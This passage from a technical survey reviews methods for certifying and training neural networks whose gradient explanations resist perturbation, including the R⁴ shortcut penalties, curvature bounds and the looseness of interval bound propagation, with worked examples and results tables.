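The maximum is the largest gradient on the masked features that changing those features can produce. In the patch example with ε = 0.5, the ball around x₂ = 0 reaches the steep stretch and the maximum is 10. With ε = 0.3 the maximum is 0, and the shortcut is again not penalised. The radius must therefore be large enough to reach across the gaps between the values the shortcut takes in training. A large radius is reasonable here because a network should ignore an irrelevant feature however much it changes.

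If the maximum is M, changing the masked features within the ball changes the score by at most M times the Euclidean length of the change, because the score can't change faster than M along the way. R⁴ thus protects predictions as well as explanations, but not against changes in the relevant features, which can still alter both. Ghitu and colleagues give a looser limit, but their proof assumes that a bounded gradient implies an equally bounded Hessian, which is false in general. For example, sin(100x)/100 has a slope of at most 1 and a second derivative of up to 100.

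Finding the maximum exactly is intractable, so Ghitu and colleagues propose three approximations. The table shows the compute each needs for one input, where one pass means a forward and a backward pass together.

| Version | Method | Estimate of the maximum | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rand-R⁴ | worst of k random changes to the masked features | too low | k passes |
| Adv-R⁴ | k steps of gradient search, clipped back into the ball | too low, or exact at best | 2k passes |
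| Cert-R⁴ | gradient box from interval bounds | never too low | 2 passes |

Cert-R⁴ computes the gradient box over inputs where each masked feature ranges over [xᵢ − εmᵢ, xᵢ + εmᵢ] and the others stay fixed. The gradient with respect to feature i then has magnitude at most max(|vᵢᴸ|, |vᵢᵁ|). The length of the vector of these values for the masked features is an upper bound on the R⁴ maximum.

### Does the penalty limit the size of the gradient or its change?

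The formulas that Ghitu and colleagues print for the three approximations don't match this objective. They measure how far the gradient moves from its value at x, whereas the objective measures how large the gradient gets. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ uses the patch as much as the earlier example does, with the score rising by 2 when the patch changes from black to white. Its gradient is constant, so the printed formulas give a penalty of zero, while the stated objective gives 2λ.

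Other parts of the paper support the version based on size. The appendix on language models and a proof for linear models both describe penalties on the size of the gradient. The printed gradient search also makes little sense for the version based on change, because it starts at x, where the change is zero. Standard software sets the slope of an absolute value to zero there, so the search would never move.

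The Decoy MNIST results also suggest that the code either penalises the size of the gradients, rather than their change, or differentiates the loss instead of the class scores. Each image in this dataset has a small grey patch in a random corner, and during training the patch's brightness reveals the digit. A linear model can read the label from the patch. If g is the brightness on a scale from 0 to 9, giving digit c the score 2cg − c² makes the digit nearest to g win, and each score has a constant gradient. A penalty on the change of the class-score gradients would therefore be zero for this shortcut, yet networks trained with Cert-R⁴ mostly ignored the patch. A penalty on the change of the loss gradient would not be zero, because the loss is curved and its gradient changes even when the scores are linear. Checking the released code would settle this, and anyone implementing the method should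 follow the stated objective.

### Accuracy when the shortcut fails

The experiments published in 2025 use small networks on four datasets. Decoy DERM adds coloured patches to the corners of DermaMNIST's skin images, and Plant contains photographs of leaves in which the background is irrelevant. Each cell below gives the average accuracy over groups of test images, then the accuracy on the worst group. Ghitu and colleagues describe IBP-Ex combined with R³ as the best method before R⁴.

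| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.89 / 22.39 | 50.32 / 48.39 | 82.02 / 51.66 | 70.83 / 52.53 |
| R³ | 92.22 / 85.43 | 68.44 / 68.32 | 72.53 / 63.00 | 74.53 / 64.80 |
| IBP-Ex + R³ | 93.07 / 88.05 | 70.15 / 70.13 | 83.33 / 70.91 | 76.48 / 75.97 |
| Rand-R⁴ | 93.29 / 88.92 | 71.13 / 69.47 | 87.28 / 78.15 | 67.23 / 66.45 |
| Adv-R⁴ | 93.47 / 89.51 | 72.26 / 70.47 | 85.65 / 66.65 | 79.58 / 79.20 |
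| Cert-R⁴ | 97.02 / 94.70 | 78.24 / 78.11 | 85.39 / 71.52 | 82.72 / 82.25 |

Cert-R⁴ did best on three of the four datasets. On Decoy MNIST it reduced the average error from 6.9% to 3.0%, and the results varied little between runs. The worst-group results on Decoy DERM are less certain, because the gap between Cert-R⁴ and the older method is 8 points and each has a standard deviation of about 5.

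On ISIC, random sampling beat the certified bound on both measures. The advantage of Cert-R⁴ over IBP-Ex with R³ in the worst group was 0.6 points, and its standard deviation was 9.2. Masks exist only for the harmless lesions with a patch, and Heo and colleagues note that the masks don't capture every misleading pattern in the data, so a tighter guarantee on the patch can't remove reliance on those other patterns. Random sampling was also unreliable. On Plant, it scored below ordinary training on average, and its worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 29 points.

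Ghitu and colleagues also offer theoretical reasons for R⁴ to beat IBP-Ex, but these are weaker than the experiments. They argue that IBP-Ex neglects changes in the gradient within the ball, but it bounds the scores everywhere in the ball, however the gradient varies. They also prove a limit for linear models that gets worse for IBP-Ex in proportion to √k, where k is the number of irrelevant features. This factor arises because the proof changes one feature at a time. If all the features change together, limiting the change in output to τ limits the length of the vector of irrelevant weights to τ/ε, whatever k is.

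### Which gradients became stable

Ghitu and colleagues also computed the average width of the gradient box in the masked region and in the relevant region, each time letting only that region's features vary. The table gives the masked width first, then the relevant width.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy DERM | ISIC | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 497 / 332 | 6,742 / 7,919 | 0.42 / 0.45 | 4,011 / 4,411 |
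| R³ | 4.4 / 7.7 | 5,763 / 5,812 | 0.0017 / 0.002 | 4,520 / 4,657 |
| IBP-Ex + R³ | 3.4 / 6.4 | 2,892 / 3,685 | 2.9 / 3.1 | 1,105 / 1,223 |
| Cert-R⁴ | 0.93 / 39.4 | 1.3 / 454 | 0.90 / 1.07 | 89 / 98 |

Cert-R⁴ worked as hoped on both decoy datasets. On Decoy MNIST, it had the narrowest intervals for the patch, while its intervals for the digit were several times wider than those of the older mask-based methods. The network could therefore still respond non-linearly to the digit.

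On Plant, both widths fell by a factor of about 45, so the penalty made the network smoother everywhere. Ghitu and colleagues note that the masks there cover a large part of each image and that loose intervals affected the result. The convolutional layers also use the same weights for the leaf and the background, which makes it harder to smooth the network's response to one without the other.

The ISIC results show that narrow intervals are not enough. R³ had by far the narrowest, but its average accuracy was 72.53%, about ten points below that of ordinary training. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that R³ learned poorly from both regions.

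### Missing and inaccurate masks

Drawing a mask for every image is laborious, so Ghitu and colleagues tested the effect of removing some of them. On Decoy MNIST, the worst-group accuracy of Cert-R⁴ hardly changed until all the masks were gone. They report that masks for 20% of the training images can be enough. The decoy patches are always in the corners, so a network that learns to ignore the corners in some images will tend to ignore them in all. A shortcut that appears in unpredictable places would probably require more masks.

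In the same test, R³ and IBP-Ex deteriorated rapidly, but the missing masks may not be the cause, because the researchers had also reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks. On Decoy MNIST, removing masks made almost no difference to the older methods when weight decay was fixed, but changing the weight decay made a large difference. Much of these methods' success seems to have come from weight decay, which is consistent with Heo and colleagues' argument. Cert-R⁴ used no weight decay on this dataset, and its accuracy collapsed only when it had no masks.

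Ghitu and colleagues then corrupted masks in four ways: enlarging them, shrinking them, shifting them slightly or moving them elsewhere. For R⁴, enlarged masks did the most damage and shrunken masks did very little. An enlarged mask covers relevant features, and the penalty then discourages the network from using them. On Decoy MNIST, R³ and IBP-Ex did slightly better than Cert-R⁴ with enlarged masks and worse with the other three kinds of error. It is therefore better to draw masks for Cert-R⁴ tightly, even if that means having fewer of them.

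With a different loss, the annotations can be less precise. In *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, Rao (2023) used bounding boxes around the objects to be recognised, which are easier to draw than precise outlines. One of the losses tested made networks focus on the object even though the boxes also contained background.

A mask only helps against shortcuts that someone has noticed. Ghitu and colleagues acknowledge that when an image contains several shortcuts, discouraging one can make the network rely more on another.

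### Larger networks without the certified bound

Ghitu and colleagues also fine-tuned two larger pretrained networks, the image classifier ResNet-18 and the language model BERT. Interval bounds scale poorly to networks of this size, so the paper gives no results for Cert-R⁴, only for Rand-R⁴ and Adv-R⁴, whose training losses provide no upper bound.

The BERT experiment used film reviews with an added shortcut. Every positive training review had the word "spielberg" added and every negative one had "jonah", while each test review had one of the two at random. Since a word can't change by a small amount, the R⁴ methods swap words from a list of known shortcuts and penalise the resulting gradients. Average accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, no better than guessing, 71.4% with R³, 78.2% with Rand-R⁴ and 86.8% with Adv-R⁴.

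The researchers trained ResNet-18 on part of Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with masks marking misleading regions. They measured relative core sensitivity, which is higher when noise in the relevant region affects the network more than noise in the masked region. It rose from 48.5 with ordinary training to 68.5 with Adv-R⁴, and accuracy was 99.1% in both cases.

### Why accuracy can rise

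Grad. Cert. lowered accuracy by up to 20 points in the experiments on medical images, while Cert-R⁴ raised it by as much as 33 points over ordinary training. These results are compatible because Grad. Cert. penalises changes in the gradient for every feature, including those the network needs, whereas the R⁴ objective penalises only the gradients of features that should have no influence. A network can therefore satisfy the R⁴ objective fully and still learn a complicated decision boundary from the other features.

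The choice of test data matters just as much. In the decoy datasets, the patch predicts the label during training but is random in the test, so an ordinary network loses accuracy by relying on it. For Plant, Heo and colleagues similarly replaced the background of the test images with a constant colour. On ISIC the patches remain, but worst-group accuracy still reveals reliance on them, because an ordinary network does worst on harmless lesions without a patch. If the shortcut had still worked in the test, ignoring it would have helped little and might have reduced accuracy. The unchanged 99.1% on Salient ImageNet is consistent with this.

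A fully connected network of that size typically reaches about 98% on ordinary MNIST, so with 97% on Decoy MNIST, Cert-R⁴ recovered nearly all of the considerable accuracy lost to the decoy. Wicker and colleagues' image experiments started from networks without a planted shortcut, so there was no such loss to recover. To compare directly how much accuracy each penalty sacrifices, one would have to train the same network once with each penalty and test it on images where every feature keeps the meaning it had in training.

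## Bounding curvature instead of intervals

Interval bounds become loose in large networks because they ignore, at every layer, how the neurons' values depend on each other. If the activation functions are smooth, another approach is to bound the network's curvature, which is the rate at which its gradient changes. If the curvature is small everywhere near x, the gradient can't change much over a short distance. The Hessian H(x), the matrix of second derivatives, measures the curvature at each input. In 2020, two groups published curvature bounds for deep networks, one to protect explanations and the other to protect predictions.

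### From curvature to a certificate

The spectral norm of a matrix, ‖H‖₂, is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. Suppose ‖H‖₂ is at most K at every point in the ball. (From here on, K stands for this limit and not for the number of layers.) Now move from x to x′ in a straight line, in many small steps. Each step changes the gradient by about H times the step, which is at most K times the length of the step. Adding up the steps gives

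‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ K·‖x′ − x‖₂.

The gradient therefore stays within Kε of its original value inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. The corners of an ℓ∞ box with the same radius are √d times as far from the center, so the limit there is Kε√d.

This gives two certificates when explanations are compared by Euclidean distance. An untargeted attack with threshold τ cannot succeed if Kε is below τ, and a targeted attack cannot succeed if the original explanation is more than τ + Kε from the target. The same certificates apply to mean squared error after squaring the distances and dividing by the number of features.

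K has to hold throughout the ball, because the gradient can change abruptly close to a point where the Hessian is almost zero. Take a single softplus neuron,

f(x) = ln(1 + e^{βx})/β,

where the sharpness β sets how closely the curve follows ReLU. Its slope rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and its second derivative peaks at β/4 when x = 0. With β = 100, the second derivative at x = 0.1 is only 0.0045. Multiplying that by a radius of 0.2 suggests that the slope can change by no more than 0.0009. But at x = −0.1 the slope is almost 0, while at x = 0.1 it is almost 1. The sound calculation uses the peak value of 25 and gives a limit of 5, which is too large to be useful but at least correct.

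Penalising the Hessian at the training inputs therefore gives no certificate, even for those inputs. Low curvature there also may not carry over to new inputs. Srinivas and colleagues found that the Hessian of the loss was more than ten times larger on test images than on training images. Some of this gap is probably due to scale, because a network is more confident on images it was trained on, and the whole gradient of its loss is smaller there.

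### The two-neuron example with smooth neurons

Replacing ReLU with softplus in the earlier example gives

f(x) = softplus(x₁ + x₂) + softplus(x₁ − x₂).

The weight vectors of the two neurons are w₁ = (1, 1) and w₂ = (1, −1), and the Hessian is

H = s₁·w₁w₁ᵀ + s₂·w₂w₂ᵀ,

where s₁ and s₂ are the second derivatives of the two neurons, each between 0 and β/4. The matrix w₁w₁ᵀ has spectral norm ‖w₁‖² = 2, and so does w₂w₂ᵀ. Each neuron therefore contributes at most 2 × β/4 = β/2, which is 5 when β = 10. Adding the two contributions gives K ≤ 10.

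The true limit is half as large, because w₁ and w₂ are at right angles. Moving the input along w₁ affects only the first neuron, and moving it along w₂ affects only the second. No direction affects both neurons at full strength, so K ≤ 5.

At x = (1, 0.9), the gradient of the smooth network is about (1.73, 0.27). In a round ball of radius 0.1, K = 5 limits the change in this gradient to 0.5. The largest actual change in the ball is 0.47, so the bound is nearly exact here, because the second neuron's pre-activation is near zero, where softplus bends most. At x = (1, 0), both neurons' pre-activations are far from zero and the gradient changes by less than 0.001, but the bound is still 0.5 because the same K has to hold across the whole input space.

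As β grows, softplus approaches ReLU and the bound grows to infinity. At β = 100, K is 50 and the limit on the change is 5. This limit is uninformative because each neuron's slope lies between 0 and 1, so no two gradients of this network can differ by more than 2.

Lowering β doesn't guarantee a small K, because changes in the weights can cancel its effect. A network with β = 1, incoming weights ten times as large and outgoing weights a tenth as large computes the same function as the one with β = 10, so K is still 5. A method that relies on smooth neurons therefore has to control the weights as well.

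### Weight decay, smoother neurons and Hessian penalties

Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, used the curvature inequality to justify three changes to training. For a fully connected network with n layers and softplus neurons, they proved that

‖H‖_F ≤ (β/4) Σ_m ‖W₁‖_F² ⋯ ‖W_m‖_F² · ‖W_{m+1}‖_F ⋯ ‖W_n‖_F,

with one term in the sum for each layer m that has an activation function. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. The bound is sound, and it is global because it depends only on the weights and β. It is also loose. In the two-neuron example with β = 10, it gives 14.1 where the best value of K is 5.

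The formula suggests two of the changes, because weight decay shrinks the weight norms and a lower β shrinks the factor in front. Training could have cancelled the effect of a lower β by rescaling the weights, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that networks trained with different values of β had similar weight norms, so lowering β did reduce the curvature.

The third change adds the Hessian at each training input to the loss:

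L(f(x), y) + ζ‖H(x)‖_F²,

where ζ sets the strength of the penalty. Calculating H exactly takes one backward pass per input value, or 3,072 passes for a 32 × 32 colour image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) uses the exact penalty as a baseline only on tabular data for this reason. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate it instead. They draw a random vector v whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The average of ‖Hv‖² over many such draws equals ‖H‖_F², because the cross terms average to zero. Hv is the gradient of the single number v·g(x), so it takes just one more backward pass. One draw per image had a relative error of about 6%.

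For ReLU networks, they derive a different bound. The gradient changes only where the path from x to x′ crosses a crease, so they multiply the squared norms of all the layers by the number of creases on the path. Their example is the two-neuron network above with its incoming weights divided by √2. On a path that crosses both creases, the bound is 2.83, while the actual change is 1.41. A certificate would also need a limit on how many creases a path in the ball can cross, which they don't provide. The bound still supports using weight decay with ReLU.

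The experiments used CIFAR-10 and a convolutional network with six layers of weights. Dombrowski and colleagues added random noise to each test image, with a standard deviation of up to 2.5% of the range of input values, and calculated the correlation between the heatmaps before and after. The table gives results at the highest noise level, with the average estimated Hessian norm in the last column.

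| Neurons | Weight decay | Hessian penalty ζ | Accuracy | Correlation | Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.75% | 0.32 | – |
| ReLU | 0.0005 | none | 88.63% | 0.45 | – |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.10% | 0.62 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | none | 88.84% | 0.49 | 91.7 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 0.0005 | none | 86.80% | 0.63 | 28.5 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁶ | 88.24% | 0.73 | 17.7 |
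| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻⁴ | 86.54% | 0.88 | 3.1 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 0.0005 | 10⁻² | 82.72% | 0.90 | 0.4 |

Weight decay of 0.005 nearly doubled the correlation without reducing accuracy below that of the original network. Adding a weak Hessian penalty to softplus and mild weight decay gave an even higher correlation, with accuracy only 0.6 points lower than that of the same network without the penalty. Raising ζ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² reduced the Hessian norm by a factor of more than seven, but it also lowered accuracy by almost 4 points and hardly raised the correlation. The gradients may have shrunk along with the Hessian, leaving their relative change about the same.

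This is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker, because the experiments test only random noise. The comparison also takes absolute values of the gradients, so it would miss a pixel whose score changed sign.

The theorem can't certify these networks because they contain max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest of several neighbouring values. The gradient can jump when a different value becomes the largest, so there is no finite curvature bound even with softplus neurons. Even without pooling, the bound would be too loose to be useful. The softplus network with β = 10 and no Hessian penalty has an average weight norm of about 11 per layer. If all six layers had that norm, the formula would give a bound of about 10¹², while the measured Hessian norm averaged 92.

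### Training on a global curvature bound

In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) include a provable curvature bound in the loss. They aim to certify predictions, so they bound the Hessian of the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival class's score.

Every hidden neuron adds a term to this Hessian. Its size depends on how fast the neuron's pre-activation can change with the input, how sharply its activation function can bend and how strongly its output can affect the lead. For each hidden layer, Singla and Feizi compute

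h · r² · S,

where h is the largest possible second derivative of the activation function. The number r limits how fast the layer's pre-activations can change, and it is the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices up to that layer (times the largest slope of the activation function for each layer in between). S is the largest effect that any one neuron in the layer can have on the lead. Adding the results for all hidden layers gives K. In the two-neuron example, h = 2.5, r = √2 and S = 1, so the formula gives 2.5 × 2 × 1 = 5, the best possible value.

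Their training loss is

L(f(x), y) + γK,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. K depends only on the weights and on which two classes are compared, so the penalty controls curvature everywhere and not just at the training inputs. To differentiate a spectral norm, they use power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until it lines up with the direction that the matrix stretches most. The weights change little between training steps, so one multiplication per step is enough to keep the vector up to date.

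A small K protects predictions because the lead at x′ is at least

lead(x) + g·(x′ − x) − (K/2)‖x′ − x‖₂²,

where g is now the gradient of the lead. If the lead is 2, its gradient has length 3 and K = 4, the lead can't reach zero within a distance of 0.5, because 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2. Singla and Feizi get a larger radius by solving an optimisation problem that uses the network itself instead of this approximation. The limit on K makes the problem convex, so a search cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best.

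The table gives their results on MNIST for a Euclidean ball of radius 1.58. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose prediction provably can't change within that ball. They also trained their networks on worst-case inputs, so the results aren't due to the curvature penalty alone.

| Layers | Accuracy, curvature training | Certified accuracy, curvature training | Certified accuracy, best interval-based method |
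|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.68% | 69.79% | 44.96% |
| 3 | 97.43% | 57.78% | 44.74% |
| 4 | 95.60% | 53.19% | 44.66% |

The interval-based networks in the last column were only 88% to 90% accurate. However, a round ball suits curvature bounds much better than it suits intervals. A box large enough to contain a ball of radius 1.58 also contains every possible image, so plain interval propagation from that box couldn't certify any prediction of a network that predicts more than one class.

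The penalty made the most difference in deeper networks. With ordinary training, a three-layer network with sigmoid neurons had an accuracy of 98.37% but no certificates at a radius of 0.5. Training with γ = 0.01 and no worst-case inputs lowered accuracy to 97.71%, but raised certified accuracy to 88.33% and the average certified radius from 0.07 to 1.08. On the network trained without the penalty, CROWN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions, certified an average radius of 0.25, so bounding curvature was the worse choice until training had reduced the curvature.

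The same K would also certify explanations, because the gradient of the lead can't change by more than Kε within an ℓ2 ball of radius ε. Singla and Feizi neither certified nor attacked explanations, so their results don't show how many would pass.

They also tried a local bound, which uses the largest second derivative each neuron can reach near x instead of the largest anywhere. For an ordinary two-layer network, this raised certified accuracy from 54.17% to 58.06%. The local bound made little difference after curvature training, and in deeper networks a straightforward version did not significantly improve on the global bound.

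### Adding layers one at a time

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, extended this approach to convolutional and residual networks. (A residual layer adds its input to its output.) Their bound grows one layer at a time. Suppose a network applies an inner function u and then an outer function v. Write Lip for the largest rate at which a function can change, and Curv for the largest rate at which its derivatives can change. Then

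Curv(v∘u) ≤ Lip(v)·Curv(u) + Curv(v)·Lip(u)².

The first term covers the curvature of u, which v may amplify. The second covers the curvature of v and contains Lip(u) twice, because u can stretch the distance between inputs before they reach v, and u's derivative also multiplies v's derivative in the chain rule.

The rule is sound but not always tighter than its predecessor. In the two-neuron example it gives about 7.1, because it treats the output layer as if it could amplify the combined change of both neurons by √2. But on a six-layer MNIST network, it gave larger certified radii than the bound of Singla and Feizi.

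Entesari and colleagues also introduce an "anchored" bound, which limits how far the gradient can move from its value at a given input x. An explanation certificate needs this kind of bound because W also compares every explanation with the original one. An ordinary curvature bound has to cover any two inputs, even if both are far from x. The anchored bound can replace some worst-case derivatives with the actual derivatives at x, which made the bounds considerably tighter on MNIST networks of various depths.

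Entesari and colleagues don't test explanations either. Their experiments certify predictions on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. With the penalty, a six-layer fully connected network kept its accuracy of about 62%, and 52.09% of test images received a certificate. A more accurate convolutional network fell from 79.95% to 61.15%, with 49.53% of images certified.

### Limiting relative change

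All the bounds so far, such as the width of the gradient box, depend on scale. Srinivas and colleagues propose a normalised curvature that removes this dependence by dividing the spectral norm of the Hessian by the length of the gradient.

Let C be the largest normalised curvature in a round ball. Over a short step, the gradient changes by at most C times its own length per unit of distance. Its length can therefore grow like compound interest, and after a distance r it is at most e^{Cr} times the original. The change in the gradient then satisfies

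‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂ / ‖g(x)‖₂ ≤ Cr·e^{Cr}.

(Adding up the changes along the path gives a slightly smaller limit, e^{Cr} − 1.) If Cr = 0.1, the explanation can move by at most 11% of its length, so it can't turn by more than about 6 degrees. If Cr = 1, the larger limit allows a change of 2.7 times the original length, which is enough to reverse the explanation completely.

This inequality is sound, but a certificate also needs an upper limit on C. Srinivas and colleagues state a theorem that limits it using the curvatures and slopes of the individual layers. The theorem is false for general networks, as f(x) = softplus(x) + softplus(−x) shows. At x = 0 the two slopes cancel and the gradient is zero, but the two second derivatives add up to β/2. The normalised curvature there is as large as one likes, depending on the small constant that prevents division by zero, while the formula in the theorem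 stays finite. In a chain of single neurons no such cancellation can happen, and a bound of this form does hold if each layer's curvature is multiplied only by the slopes of the layers before it. (The formula they print for this case also includes the layer's own slope, which can make the limit too small.)

One can still get a sound relative certificate by computing an absolute limit K with one of the earlier methods and dividing Kε by the length of the gradient at x. In the two-neuron example this gives 0.5/1.75, or about 0.29, so the explanation can't turn by more than 17 degrees. The actual largest turn in the ball is about 14.5 degrees.

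The training method doesn't use the theorem's formula directly. Its networks, which Srinivas and colleagues call low-curvature neural networks, have three unusual components:

- Every convolutional or fully connected layer has its weights rescaled so that its spectral norm is 1.
- Batch normalisation layers have a limit γ on how much they can amplify their input, and training can adjust γ.
- The neurons use centred softplus, which is softplus minus ln(2)/β, and training can adjust β in each layer.

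Centring matters when β is small because ordinary softplus equals ln(2)/β at zero, which becomes huge as β shrinks. Centred softplus stays at zero there and approaches the straight line x/2. The penalty is a weighted sum of all the β values and the logarithms of all the γ values. It applies to the whole input space, and the network is linear if the penalty reaches zero. But a small positive penalty doesn't give a proven limit on C.

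The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small colour photographs in 100 classes. The curvature figures are averages over test images. CURE is an earlier method that penalises an estimate of curvature at the training inputs.

| Training | Accuracy | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.42% | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 100 |
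| Low-curvature network | 77.30% | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 160 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 77.20% | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 270 |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 77.29% | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 350 |
| CURE | 76.48% | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 500 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 77.44% | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 100 |
| Adversarial training | 76.96% | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 500 |

Low-curvature training reduced normalised curvature by about three quarters with almost no loss of accuracy. But softplus with weight decay, the simpler method of Dombrowski and colleagues, did just as well on both measures and trained faster. The new components of low-curvature training have a clear advantage only when combined with a penalty on gradient size, and that combination reduced normalised curvature more than tenfold.

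The two penalties work well together because the loss has two sources of curvature. One is the curvature of the class scores, which the low-curvature components reduce. The other is the curvature of the loss function itself. Its effect grows with the square of the scores' gradients, so penalising gradient size reduces it. This also explains why a penalty on gradient size alone made the explanations more stable relative to their size, not just smaller.

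Srinivas and colleagues tested stability by adding random noise of a fixed length to the images. The gradients of the combined networks changed about ten times less, relative to their length, than those of ordinary networks. Srinivas and colleagues didn't attack the explanations or certify them, and the averages in the table can't serve as certificates because the inequality needs the largest normalised curvature in the ball.

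*The Curvature Rate λ* (Poschl, 2025) proposes using how fast a network's successive derivatives grow as another measure that doesn't depend on the size of the gradients. A penalty based on this growth rate made small networks flatter on half-moons and MNIST data. Like normalised curvature, the growth rate measures how non-linear a network is but doesn't provide a limit on how far an explanation can change.

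### How curvature bounds compare with intervals

Which bound is better often depends on the shape of the perturbation ball. The table shows both bounds for the two-neuron network with softplus neurons and β = 10. The interval method encloses the round ball in a box of the same radius.

| Region around (1, 0.9) | Largest actual change | Curvature bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round ball, ε = 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
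| Box, ε = 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The difference is small with only two features, but for an image with 784 pixels, √d is 28, so a curvature bound for the box is 28 times as large as for the ball. Both bounds are sound, so one can compute both and keep the smaller.

A curvature bound is also less informative about individual features, because it limits only the total length of the change in the gradient. An attacker might concentrate all of that change on gender or on a single pixel. The gradient box gives each feature its own interval, so it is better for showing that a particular feature can't reach the top five.

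Curvature bounds exclude ReLU, the most common activation function in image classifiers, while intervals work for both ReLU and smooth activations. The smoothest activations are also not always best. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the activation function's largest second derivative and found that predictions were most robust when it was between 4 and 10. For softplus, that would mean a β between 16 and 40, well above the values that gave Dombrowski and colleagues the most stable explanations. The two findings may not conflict, since the first concerns predictions under adversarial training and the second explanations under random noise.

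However, curvature bounds can cover some layers that Wicker and colleagues' interval method doesn't handle. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) derives a curvature bound for a block with a normalisation layer that rescales activations according to their size, although for a purpose unrelated to explanations.

A global curvature bound requires very little computation at test time, because K is computed once for each class or pair of classes and then applies to every input and every radius. The gradient box must be recalculated for each input and each ε, but it adapts to the input, whereas a global K gives every input the same limit. In the ReLU version of the example, the box shrinks to a single point at ε = 0.04 because no neuron can switch.

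Both methods have trouble with deep networks. Curvature bounds multiply the norms of the layers, so they can grow exponentially with depth. But if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1, the bound of Entesari and colleagues becomes a sum with one term per layer. This restriction doesn't help intervals as much. For example, multiplying by the matrix with rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 never changes the length of a vector, but the interval rule uses the absolute values of the weights and widens both intervals by a factor of √2. After ten such layers, the intervals are 32 times as wide, even if the activation functions change nothing. Networks restricted in this way also tend to be less accurate. One that Entesari and colleagues used as a baseline reached 57.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adding their curvature penalty lowered this to 53.2%.

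## How loose the bounds are and how large a network they can handle

The gradient box can be far larger than the set of gradients the network can produce, because interval arithmetic does not account for how the numbers depend on one another. This looseness limits how large a network the method can certify.

### Where intervals lose precision

The extreme case is a pair of identical neurons with opposite outgoing weights:

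f(x) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The output is zero for every input, so the gradient is also zero. At x = (1, 0.9) with ε = 0.1, the pre-activation of both copies lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so both are unstable. The first copy adds between 0 and 1 to the gradient with respect to x₁, and the second adds between −1 and 0. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [−1, 1] and gives the same interval for x₂, so δ = (2, 2). A gradient of 1 would require the first copy to be on while the second is off, which can't happen because they receive the same input. With a hundred such pairs, the reported width would be 200 for each feature, although the gradient would still be zero.

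Exact copies are unlikely in a trained network, but neurons with similar incoming weights cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

Errors from the forward pass then make the backward pass worse. Suppose the pair feeds into a second layer:

f(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.75).

The pair cancels, so the outer neuron's pre-activation is x₁ − 0.75, which lies between 0.15 and 0.35. The neuron is therefore always on, and the gradient is (1, 0) throughout the ball. But interval arithmetic bounds the difference between the two copies by [−0.3, 0.3], and so the outer pre-activation by [−0.15, 0.65]. This range includes zero, so the method treats the outer neuron as unstable. The interval for the gradient with respect to x₁ becomes [−1, 2], instead of the [0, 2] it would have been if the forward pass had shown that the neuron is always on.

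*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) analyses how this slack grows in networks without activation functions. The exact radius of the output is |W_K ⋯ W₁|ε. Interval propagation gives |W_K| ⋯ |W₁|ε because it takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which stops positive and negative terms from cancelling. The paper defines tightness as the exact radius divided by the interval radius, so it is 1 when intervals are exact and 0 for the cancelling pair.

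In a network with random starting weights, the tightness of interval bounds provably falls polynomially with network width and exponentially with depth. With independent normal weights of mean zero and 100 neurons per layer, the intervals are roughly 8 times too wide after one hidden layer. Each further hidden layer multiplies this by about 8 again, so with three the intervals are about 500 times too wide. The backward pass multiplies by the same matrices, transposed, so any interval width that an unstable neuron adds to the gradient grows in the same way on its path back to the input.

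### Linear bounds on the gradient

Linear relaxation bounds each quantity between two linear functions of the previous layer's values instead of two fixed numbers. If two quantities depend on the same earlier value, their linear functions both contain it, so the terms with that value can partly cancel when the quantities are combined.

In the second example, let a be the shared pre-activation of the two copies, which lies in [−0.1, 0.3]. On that range, ReLU(a) lies between the lines a and 0.75(a + 0.1). The difference between the copies is therefore at most 0.75(a + 0.1) − a, which never exceeds 0.1, whereas interval bounds gave a maximum of 0.3. The outer pre-activation is then at least 0.05, which proves that the outer neuron is on.

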